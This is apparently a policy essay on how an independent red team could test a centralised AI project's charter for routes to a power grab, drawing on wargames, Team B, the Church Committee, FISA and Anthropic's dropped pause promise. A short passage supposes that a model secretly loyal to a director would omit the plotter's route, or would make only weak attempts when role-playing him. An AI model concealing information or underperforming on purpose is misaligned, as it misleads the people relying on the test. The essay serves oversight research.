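A test for power grabs would be seriously limited if the model playing a leader were too cautious. President Yoon's declaration of martial law was reckless, and a cautious model playing him might never have tried it. A red team could test the same charter with several invented leaders, such as a patient schemer, a frightened president facing prosecution, and a director who sincerely believes that only he can keep the AI safe.

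The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a more specialised AI opponent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game on 21 July 2026 in which members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played the Chinese government. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

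The agent attacked West Coast ports first and disrupted them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed, so the agent added attacks on the software and IT companies that the military relied on. On its third move, it attacked the data used to schedule cargo. The agent learned what the Americans were neglecting from each of their defensive moves.

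Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding of CSIS want Congress to test the relevant parts of a bill against a capable AI opponent while drafting it. A power red team would do something very similar with a charter. But the evidence for their proposal is one game with a simple scoring rule, and no human team played Beijing for comparison. A charter has no equivalent of the game's ten targets and supply of tokens, so someone would have to judge questions such as whether a general would accept a forged order, and an AI umpire could be wrong about that every time.

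AI could still widen the search. The red team could give a model the draft charter and ask it to play an ambitious director trying to seize power, repeating the exercise 1,000 times with different allies, crises and clauses missing from the charter. People would then read the successful attempts, discard the absurd ones and replay the most plausible with experienced officials. Finding even one route that no human had thought of would make the runs useful.

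The red team should use models from several developers, including some outside the project. A model secretly loyal to the director might leave out the route he planned to use to seize power. A model trained to refuse illegal orders might make only weak attempts when playing a plotter, and the red team could wrongly conclude that the charter is strong.

### Why a game can't give the odds

Games are good at showing that a clause is unclear or that two officials both think they are in charge. One clear example is enough to justify fixing the clause. However, how often the plotter wins in these games is very weak evidence of what would happen in the real world.

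The small number of games is part of the problem. The president's team overwhelmed its opponents in two of the Brennan Center's five games. Even if all five had been identical and perfectly realistic, that result would be consistent with a true rate of such victories from about 5 to 85 per cent.

Running 1,000 games with AI would narrow the range of estimates, but the umpires' assumptions would still determine the answer. The Brennan Center's controller rolled two 20-sided dice to decide whether soldiers and protesters would clash violently. If a total of 12 or less had meant bloodshed, the chance would have been 16.5 per cent. With a limit of 16, it would have been 30 per cent, and more rolls would not have shown which limit was more realistic.

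It is also unclear how much these exercises improve decisions. None of them compared participants with a similar group who had only read a briefing. A power red team could make that comparison cheaply. Its organisers would hide ten known weaknesses in a practice charter, ask one group of officials to review the text and another to play it out, and see which group found more. If the reviewers found just as many, the government could save the cost of a conference room and the time of 35 people.

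The red team could also estimate how many weaknesses it had missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in a charter, a separate team finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the weaknesses the first team found, so it has probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which gives a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. The true number left is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious weaknesses and miss the subtle ones.

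## Who should carry out the red team

The main difficulty in choosing the red team is that the project's sponsor will normally decide who reads the charter. A president who orders a centralised project is one of the people most able to abuse it, yet he would also control the team's budget, security clearances and access to the drafts. Two teams can compare their lists of weaknesses only if both are allowed to read the whole charter.

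A recent American dispute illustrates how much that control can matter. In May 2025, an intelligence employee complained that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had restricted a secret report for political reasons. The law let the employee take the complaint to Congress, but only after getting instructions from Gabbard's own office on how to send it securely, as Bertrand explains in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (2026). The intelligence agencies' inspector general asked for the instructions at least once a month.

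Gabbard gave final approval on 30 January 2026, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. A few congressional leaders then read the complaint on condition that they return it. AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) reports that her office warned the employee's lawyer of possible criminal charges if he revealed secrets while briefing lawmakers.

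Gabbard denied wrongdoing, and two inspectors general found the allegation about the report not credible. A government shutdown also caused some of the delay. But a power red team with a much stronger finding might have had to wait for the same office.

### What the team would need

The sponsor should not be able to appoint the team, dismiss it or stop its pay. A legislature could provide the whole budget at the start and hire the members for a fixed term. It should also bar them from working for the project for some years afterwards, because someone hoping for a seat on the project's permanent board has a reason to soften their criticism. This ban would put off some good candidates.

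The team would need the full charter, including secret annexes, contracts and side letters. A sponsor could hand over the charter but keep the important terms in a side letter to one company, so the founders should sign a list of every related agreement.

The red team would need people from several professions, because no single one provides enough expertise. An AI researcher could tell whether a director can secretly retrain a model, but probably not whether a colonel may refuse an order. A constitutional lawyer would know who can lift martial law, but might overlook the officer who controls the airspace. The team would also need people who have worked in the armed forces and intelligence, and someone who has studied how past coups succeeded.

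| Candidate | Who could remove it or cut its money | What it can see today | What it would need to learn or hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project staff | The director or president | What their jobs require | Constitutional law, past coups |
| Inspectors general | The president or an agency head | Their own agency's records | Frontier AI, past coups |
| Government Accountability Office | Congress | Agency records, if agencies cooperate | Frontier AI, past coups |
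| AI security institutes | Their own government | Models that developers share | Constitutional law, past coups |
| Retired judges | Whoever appoints them | Nothing without new authority | AI, military practice |
| Allied governments | Their own voters and legislatures | What the sponsor shares | The sponsor's law and politics |
| AI company employees | Their employers | Their company's models | Law, military and intelligence practice |
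| Outside researchers and civil society | Their donors | Published documents | Current secret practice |

### Candidates inside government

The project's own staff would know how the work is really done. For example, a charter might require two people to approve each change to a model, and only the staff would know that one of them always signs whatever the other signs. But the staff's jobs depend on the people they would be testing. In March 2026, the board that hears federal employees' appeals ruled that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove "inferior officers", who usually work under Senate-confirmed officials. An appeals court has agreed to consider the issue, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. Until the courts settle the issue, the red team would do better to interview staff in confidence than to make them members.

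Inspectors general are experienced investigators with legal powers, but their weakness is again who can dismiss them. According to Lawfare, the president appoints a little under half of them, and the heads of the agencies they watch appoint the rest and can dismiss them. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump had fired nearly 20 by June 2026. A judge found the January 2025 firings unlawful but pointed out that Trump could repeat them after giving notice and a reason, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*.

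Many of the posts then stayed empty, and more than half of the presidentially appointed ones were vacant at the end of 2025, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Alms and Katz, 2026) found that the inspectors general of cabinet departments issued 15 per cent fewer audits in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. The drop could reflect a shortage of staff as much as political pressure. But the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general had been a senior adviser to the secretary she now watches, which would rule her out of any serious red team.

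The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is a better candidate. It has almost 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. Its new strategic plan covers autonomous systems and AI-assisted decisions in national security, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Targets AI, Cybersecurity Oversight in New Strategic Plan*.

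The GAO has a legal right to agencies' information but can struggle to get it. It spent 18 months examining what government data the staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, could reach at six agencies. Two agencies did not answer its requests about DOGE's access. A third argued that the GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance* reports that, in a separate audit, the president's executive office did not respond to requests for DOGE staff's training records and financial disclosures. Agencies that ignore such requests would probably also ignore questions about a secret AI charter.

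The GAO has also lost technical staff. Almost 200 people have left the agency, and its information technology group was among the hardest hit, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. Forethought wants Congress to expand the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional advisory body that closed in 1995.

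The choice of the GAO's next head could matter even more. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior White House budget official, for a 15-year term. A ten-member commission is supposed to recommend at least three candidates first, but the White House did not use it. On 1 December a Senate committee advanced Ueland by eight votes to seven, along party lines, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Ueland says he would not be a lackey, and he might well be independent, but the sponsor of a centralised project should not be able to choose its auditor this way.

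AI security institutes know frontier models better than any other public inspectors. Developers let Britain's AI Security Institute examine some models before release. But the institute is part of the government, so if it ran the red team it would have to role-play its own ministers. It also specialises in models and knows little about this kind of crisis. It would help more by lending specialists to a red team than by running one.

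A retired judge would make a good chair for the team, because judges are used to reading secret evidence and hearing both sides. Sitting American federal judges could not review a draft charter, because since 1793 they have refused to give legal advice outside a real case, but retired judges could. In Britain, serving or retired senior judges already review warrants for the most intrusive surveillance, although the prime minister appoints them to that role. The chair would need a new law granting the power to demand documents, and colleagues who understood the models.

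### Candidates outside government

AI company employees have the best technical knowledge, and some bargaining power while the project still needs to recruit them. Forethought suggests that researchers sign individual pledges to boycott certain uses of their work. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which people from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. The federation supported a law that put atomic energy under civilian control. But employees often own shares in their companies, and a red team member with a fortune in one company's stock might overlook a clause that favours that company. The red team could require members to sell such shares, or use the employees only as advisers.

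Allied governments can say things that no American official could safely say, and their intelligence services already study coups. But they have no right to see another country's charter, and they would look hardest for dangers to themselves. The United States could also shut them out, as it did to Britain when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most nuclear cooperation, even though British scientists had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos.

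Outside researchers and civil society groups can publish what they find, and no president can sack them. Forethought wants them to track emergency declarations, AI purchases and changes in what the government keeps secret, and to file regular freedom of information requests. It accepts that this would be hardest for secret work, which would probably make up much of what a centralised project does.

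### Team B

A red team with plenty of expertise and access can still produce a predictable report if the sponsor chose its members for their opinions. The US president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought that official estimates underrated Soviet nuclear forces, and in August 1975 it proposed that outsiders examine the same evidence. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The board helped pick the outsiders, who worked in three groups known together as Team B.

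Two groups studied technical questions, and the third studied Soviet aims. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the technical groups worked well with government analysts and made a useful contribution. The third group represented only one side of the debate, and the committee judged its outcome "predetermined". The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous outsiders. Garbled, one-sided details then leaked to the press.

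Members' opinions probably had less influence on the answers to technical questions. A power red team would face both technical questions and questions that depend more on opinion. Supporters and opponents of a president can agree on how many votes are needed to amend a charter, but they may disagree completely about whether he would send troops to a data centre.

Some of Team B's predictions were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but only 235 were in service by then, according to *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a critical opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times. Its defenders reply that it correctly identified analysts' mistakes. *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) argues that some of those mistakes, such as looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation, still distort American assessments.

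In the committee's own report, two senators also defended the choice of members. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the official estimates, since the aim was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had criticised the procedure without asking which side was right.

Moynihan has a good point that applies to red teams generally. They shouldn't be filled with people who already like the charter. But members can all be eager to break the charter and still suspect different people. This matters because a president could appoint nine fierce critics of the AI companies, who would find real weaknesses but never think to play the role of a president trying to seize power.

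A biased selection can also look fair. Suppose 40 people are qualified and ten of them consider the president the main danger. If he chooses nine members, he can leave out all ten and truthfully say that every member is an expert. A random draw would leave out all ten only about 5 per cent of the time. The legislature could therefore agree on a list of qualified people, draw some of the members from it by lot, and then check that the team has someone from each field it needs.

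### Three workable arrangements

**Congress could create a single team** in the same law that funds the project. Party leaders in Congress would choose equal numbers of members, the GAO would supply staff, and a retired judge could chair it. This is the simplest arrangement, and one body would be responsible for the result.

Having the legislature choose the red team works best when it is willing to oppose the president. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, as Curlee notes in *After Good Faith* (2026), so a team chosen by the new majority would answer to Trump's opponents, whereas the outgoing majority would have chosen his allies. Letting each party choose half the team would reduce that swing but could produce deadlock, so each half should be free to publish findings the other rejects. The law should also let minority members demand documents, which would remove the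 objection the GAO faced in its DOGE audit.

Each political party could appoint its own red team, with the same documents, money and deadline. Wallop wanted something similar for intelligence, with separate teams each making the best case the evidence allowed. A team chosen by the president's party might go easy on him, but the other party's team would have good reason to be tough.

This arrangement costs more and needs twice as many experts with security clearances. Both parties might also ignore the same problem. For instance, both might like a clause that gave congressional leaders early access to the best models. But when one party holds the presidency and both chambers, rival teams are probably safer than a single team, because the opposition can still appoint its own team and get the documents.

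A cleared team and a public team could share the work. The cleared team would read everything. The public team would read only the published charter and could publish whatever it found. Having a public team would partly answer the objection to small secret groups that Kokotajlo raises in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

The public team could send each attack it devised to the cleared team, which would reply that the secret annexes block the attack, make it easier or make no difference. These replies would usually reveal little, though the cleared team would need to withhold some. If the president revoked the cleared team's access halfway through, the replies would stop and the public team could announce that they had. The arrangement fails if nearly all of the charter is secret. The annexes should therefore contain details such as locations and technical specifications,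 while the public text should specify who has authority over what.

All three arrangements depend on security clearances, which the executive branch grants. Members of Congress can see classified material without a clearance, but their staff cannot, so a president could block the experts he least wants on the team. Congress could begin with people who already hold clearances and require the executive branch to explain any refusal in writing within 30 days. Courts are often reluctant to overrule a president on clearances, so withholding the project's money until the team is complete would probably work better than suing.

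For an American project, the best choice is probably a security-cleared team with members from both parties, working alongside a public team. This arrangement would be slow to set up, so in a crisis, a legislature with only a week might have to settle for a single team of GAO staff and borrowed specialists.

### How an international project changes the choice

Allied governments are much stronger candidates to run the red team when they are founding members of the project. They have to read the treaty before signing it, they can refuse to sign, and no other member can dismiss their officials. Member states, rather than political parties, could therefore appoint the rival teams.

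The founders should not choose a single team by an ordinary vote, because under MacAskill's draft treaty the United States could then appoint every member. They could instead appoint two teams, one from the United States and its four close intelligence partners, and another from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The second team would probably start with less access to secret material, so the founders would have to agree beforehand to give both teams the same documents. They should also disclose any private agreements between member countries. For example, a promise of extra computing power to Britain could explain why Britain was ignoring a weakness that worried Japan.

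However, governments can share interests that conflict with those of their own citizens. All nine governments might welcome a clause letting each use the models to watch its domestic opposition, and neither team would have much reason to object. A public team with members from several countries would be more likely to flag the clause. National legislatures could also send their own auditors. CERN is a modest precedent, since a member state's national audit office checks its accounts, but checking a laboratory's spending is far easier than testing a treaty for power grabs.

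### Who receives findings about the sponsor

Suppose the red team discovers that a president could escape the project's logging rules by moving a model to a military network. If the full report goes to the president first, he can use the loophole and delay everyone else's copy. But the drafters need to hear about the problem quickly, or they cannot fix it.

The team could give the drafters the fix, which is to extend the logging rules to military networks. At the same time, it could send the full account to senior members of both parties on the relevant congressional committees and leave a sealed copy with a retired judge. In an international project, someone in each founding country's legislature should receive the account. A clever president could often work out the route to a power grab from the fix, so the drafters should make the change before the team publishes anything about it.

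Nobody implicated by a finding should decide who receives it or when. The law would have to let the team brief the named recipients directly, without instructions from an office under suspicion. If the finding also implicated the congressional leaders, perhaps because they had negotiated private access for themselves, the sealed copy would go to recipients outside their control, such as a cleared panel chosen in advance by the opposing parties.

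Most findings would describe opportunities to seize power, and it would be unfair to present them as accusations. The team should write that "the president" could avoid the logs, without suggesting that the current one plans to. If the team found evidence of actual wrongdoing, such as a signed letter promising the director a private, unlogged model, it should pass the evidence to prosecutors, or to the legislature if the prosecutors answered to a suspect. The director should get a chance to reply, but only after the evidence has reached someone he cannot control.

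The legislature should also set a date for publishing a summary, such as 60 days after the team finishes. Team B's leaks gave the public a distorted account of secret work, and team members have less reason to leak their own accounts if they know a fair summary is coming.

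## Whether findings made before launch can bind the project afterwards

Suppose the drafters take the red team's advice and extend the project's logging rules to military networks. A year after launch, the president cites a foreign threat and signs an order exempting those networks for 90 days, then keeps renewing it. The order restores a weakness that the drafters had properly fixed. Forethought's 2025 paper on coups acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its recommended safeguards on the way to seizing power.

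A clean report might even make a power grab more likely. An officer might ask fewer questions about an order from a project that independent experts had approved, and legislators might vote for a project they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 30 per cent chance of approval and, if launched, a 10 per cent chance of leading to a power grab. If the red team's repairs cut the risk after launch to 6 per cent, but its clean report doubles the chance of approval to 60 per cent, the overall chance of a power grab through the project rises from 3 to 3.6 per cent.

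That calculation assumes the alternative carries no risk. If competing companies would pose a 4 per cent risk, the red team lowers the total risk from 5.8 to 5.2 per cent. Either way, the team should never call a charter safe. It could list the routes to a power grab it tried and the people each one now requires, and give a date after which nobody should rely on the findings.

### What it would take to undo a repair

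The table lists five ways to hold a repair in place, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What holds the repair in place | Who could undo it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Published advice | The sponsor alone | Nothing, unless someone compares the charter with the advice |
| A duty to respond | The sponsor, by giving a reason | A written refusal |
| Money or legal authority that depends on the repair | A majority in the legislature, or a president who finds other money | A vote or a budget dispute |
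| Partners' vetoes | The partners, under pressure or in return for a favour | Perhaps nothing, if the partners give in privately |
| Computing power held by several parties | Whoever can seize or replace the others' machines | Police at a data centre, or a large building site |

Advice is easy to ignore, though a journalist who learned of the 90-day exemption could at least point to the page where it was predicted. Under a duty to respond, a named official has to state any refusal. The US Energy Secretary, for example, has to state publicly whether he accepts the recommendations of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. But a president could meet such a duty by writing that he disagreed for reasons of national security.

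Congress could go further and release the project's money in stages, each only after the Government Accountability Office confirms that the repairs are still in force. A later majority could repeal that condition. The president might also get around it by finding money elsewhere in the budget, as the attorney general did in the 2024 games. The law would therefore have to bar other sources of money, including the project's own income.

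A partner's veto works only if the project can't proceed without the partner's consent. The consent rule that MacAskill left out of his draft treaty would stop the United States from amending the treaty on its own, but it wouldn't physically stop anyone from using a model already running in Texas. Dividing the computing power between several owners would make that harder. A president who wanted all of it would have to seize the other owners' data centres or build new ones, which takes a long time and a lot of electricity.

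Even a physical limit can fail without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and the project is allowed only 50,000. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a third of its previous level each year, the project could train the same model on its own chips after about eight months. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and someone outside the project would have to measure the improvement.

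The order in the table is only a rough guide. A law that both parties support may outlast a division of computing power if every data centre is in one country. How quickly a safeguard can be removed also matters, because people who object need time to act before it is gone. In the logging example, the charter could delay any exemption until 30 days after the president notified the leaders of both parties. That might be too slow during a real attack, so the charter could let him delay showing the logs to overseers but never let him stop the logging.

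### The atomic bomb after the war

Congress has previously taken a secret weapons project away from the people running it. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. Scientists from the Manhattan Project lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon sponsored a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. On 1 January 1947 a commission of five civilians took over the project's laboratories and factories. The commission had to keep a new joint committee of Congress fully informed.

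A legislature can restrain a project after launch, as Congress did in 1946, but the conditions then were unusually favorable. The war was over, and the army needed Congress to pay for the next year's work. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, could not use the bomb to replace his scientists or watch his critics. President Truman also supported civilian control, and he gave up little power by doing so because he appointed the commissioners.

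Civilian custody of the bombs was one of the main safeguards in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the act let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver them to the armed forces. Truman refused to hand over the stockpile in 1948, then began small transfers in 1951, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of it. Congress didn't have to repeal any part of the act for this to happen. A red team reading the bill in 1946 could have found the clause that allowed it, although Congress might reasonably have wanted to keep that clause in case of war.

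### Surveillance law after the Church Committee

In January 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. Its staff reviewed 110,000 documents and found, among other things, that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King. The committee made 96 recommendations, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

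Some of the reforms that followed lasted much longer than others. President Jimmy Carter issued an executive order with new rules for the agencies, and his successor revoked it in 1981. The permanent intelligence committee that the Senate created in 1976 still exists. So does the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which required the government to get warrants from a special court for intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

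A permanent overseer can survive and still miss important abuses. Before FISA passed, the new committee expected its safeguards to prevent "any recurrence of the abuses of the past". But after the attacks of September 2001, the government bypassed the court to conduct surveillance on Americans. Two *New York Times* reporters revealed this to the public in 2005, according to the National Constitution Center. Much of what the public later learned about secret surveillance came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, rather than from Congress (Welna, 2015).

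The law also made surveillance more respectable. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1984), a senior National Security Agency official explains that the law's most important benefit was Congress's approval of operations that had rested on the president's authority alone. Officials had become much less afraid of personal lawsuits. The court approved 319 applications in 1980 and 549 in 1983.

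An FBI official attributed the rise to better resources and more cautious foreign spies. The committee also found that officials reviewed requests carefully and had turned some down, so the law may well have prevented an unknown number of abuses. But fear of a lawsuit is one reason officials hesitate, and a charter approved by a red team could remove that hesitation, as the law could.

More recently, surveillance under one part of the law continued past its expiry date. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, and it sweeps up some Americans' messages too. Congress let it lapse on 12 June 2026. The law still allows collection until the court's yearly approval runs out, and companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The court had given its latest approval in March, so collection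 could continue for about nine months after the lapse.

An AI charter with an expiry date would need to list exactly what stops on that day. If only the authority to train new models lapsed, the president could keep using the existing ones.

Lawmakers can also restore a lapsed power with little separate debate. In November two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took over (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One option was to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, though *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes that plan as unsettled.

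### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The leaders of a centralised project could give most of the same reasons for dropping their own promises.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a careful developer can't make the world safe by stopping on its own. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

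In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competition and growth than in safety, and the company thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

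Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise also gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger a pause. The policy's exception in case competitors were less careful was in a footnote, so many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. People may therefore have trusted the company more than its own text justified, which is a small-scale example of the danger of false legitimacy.

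Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company admitted its limits than maintained a promise it wouldn't honour. This is fair, but a legislature that had approved a project because of such a promise would want more than an honest explanation if the project withdrew it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, and by 26 May 2026 it had published three further revisions with the changes marked. Anyone could therefore see that the promise had been removed, but nobody outside the company had the power to prevent it.

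The leaders of a centralised project would have no domestic competitors to blame, but they could make the same argument about China. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If a project adopted that rule, its own leaders would judge how far ahead of China they were, probably from secret evidence.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still postponed training its next model in November by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has proposed placing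 independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They could confirm a pause but would need legal power to enforce one.

More than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). It seems that even many people inside these companies do not want to rely on each company to restrain itself.

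### When to test again

A jump in capability should prompt a new test. If a model can do the work of the project's security staff, a route to power that needed 40 people may now need three. Military use creates new routes to power, because the models would give orders to forces as well as answer questions. A new director may have friends in posts that served as a check on the previous director. Emergency powers can suspend several safeguards at once.

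The dispute over Section 702, a US surveillance power, shows how much a change of leadership can matter. According to *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026), Representative Jim Himes said the parties had been "on the cusp" of an extension until President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then refused to renew the power, although the law was the same as it had been a week earlier, because they feared Pulte would use the intelligence agencies against Trump's opponents. If a red team had tested the power on the assumption that the director was trustworthy, it would have had to start again.

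Appointments, military contracts and declarations of emergency make good triggers because they usually leave a dated record. A jump in capability is harder to identify, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds. The charter could use rough signs that outsiders can check, such as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training or a 25% drop in the number of human researchers. The project's leaders should not be the only people who decide whether a trigger has occurred.

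Regular tests would catch changes that no trigger covered. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a project might do something similar. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six months at that rate would bring about as much progress as a year used to. The interval between tests should probably shorten when progress speeds up.

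Full tests every few months would exhaust the team and delay useful work, so most repeat tests should cover only the routes that a change affects. After a declaration of emergency, for example, the team might spend a week testing only the emergency clauses. The charter should also specify what happens if a test is late. If the project can carry on as before, its leaders have a strong incentive to hand over documents slowly. Barring the project from training or deploying anything new until the test is finished would give them a reason to hurry, but it would also give the red team a lot of power, so the red team would need a deadline too.

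### What to publish

Publishing findings lets people outside the team check whether a repair works and notice if it later disappears, but it might also show someone how to carry out a power grab. The Church Committee faced a similar problem and held most of its hearings in private, using a few public ones to explain carefully chosen cases. President Gerald Ford wanted it to release only a summary of its findings, but it published six volumes totaling 2,702 pages, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. Critics complained that congressional inquiries were damaging the agencies' security.

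Most of what the committee published was about abuses that had already happened. A power red team would be describing abuses that nobody had yet tried, so it has more reason to be cautious about publishing. Once the drafters have fixed a weakness, though, the team can usually publish both the weakness and the fix. Readers could then test the fix, and some would find ways around it that the team had missed.

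Unfixed weaknesses are harder to handle, but they are the ones the public most needs to know about before launch. The team might report, for instance, that the emergency clause lets one person suspend all outside access, without explaining which officials an attacker would replace first.

Keeping the findings secret may protect less than it seems to. A president has plenty of lawyers and might soon have a model that can find the same route to a power grab in an hour, while the opposition and the press may have neither. Leaving out the steps would hinder a junior official or a foreign agent more than a president. The case for publishing therefore gets stronger as models improve, at least for weaknesses that only the project's leaders could use.

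Someone still has to check what the team leaves out. Anthropic's policy has a useful procedure for this, in which an outside reviewer reads the full risk report and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. But the company chooses the reviewer, and the review is required only for highly capable models whose reports the company considers significantly redacted. The sponsor of a centralised project should not be able to choose the reviewer or decide whether a report is redacted enough to need review.

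### Seizing power to stop a rival

If the red team finds that the director could use the project for a coup, a president who takes the finding seriously may make the dangerous choice of putting a loyal friend in charge. The director may be just as afraid of the president and seize power first, and each can describe his own power grab as a defence against the other's.

One reply is that very few people can win this contest, and alliances formed to win it may not last, so most leaders would do better to keep power divided. Whether a leader would depends on how much he values ruling alone. If sharing power is worth one point to him and losing it is worth nothing, then as one of five equally strong contenders he has a one in five chance of winning, and he should try only if ruling alone is worth more than five points to him. Few people probably want power that much.

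Fear weakens this reply. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody else will seize power while he holds back, restraint is worth only half a point, and ruling alone needs to be worth only two and a half points to justify seizing power himself. If the project has launched and gives him an 80 per cent chance of success, he would gain by striking first even if he valued ruling alone at only 0.7 points, less than he values sharing power.

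The numbers are invented and leave out conscience, loyalty and the harm to everyone else. But they suggest that the reply is much more convincing before launch, when no contender is far ahead, and that leaders need to see that their rivals can't easily seize power either. Inspectors whom both sides trust could help, as could giving each side the same findings at the same time.

Democracies sometimes restrict people who threaten democracy. Germany's constitution allows a ban on parties that try to destroy the democratic order, but only the constitutional court can impose one, and the government has to prove its case there. The red team could apply a similar test to any repair someone proposes out of fear of a particular rival. If the president wants to stop the director from using a model without logs, the repair should also stop the president from doing so.
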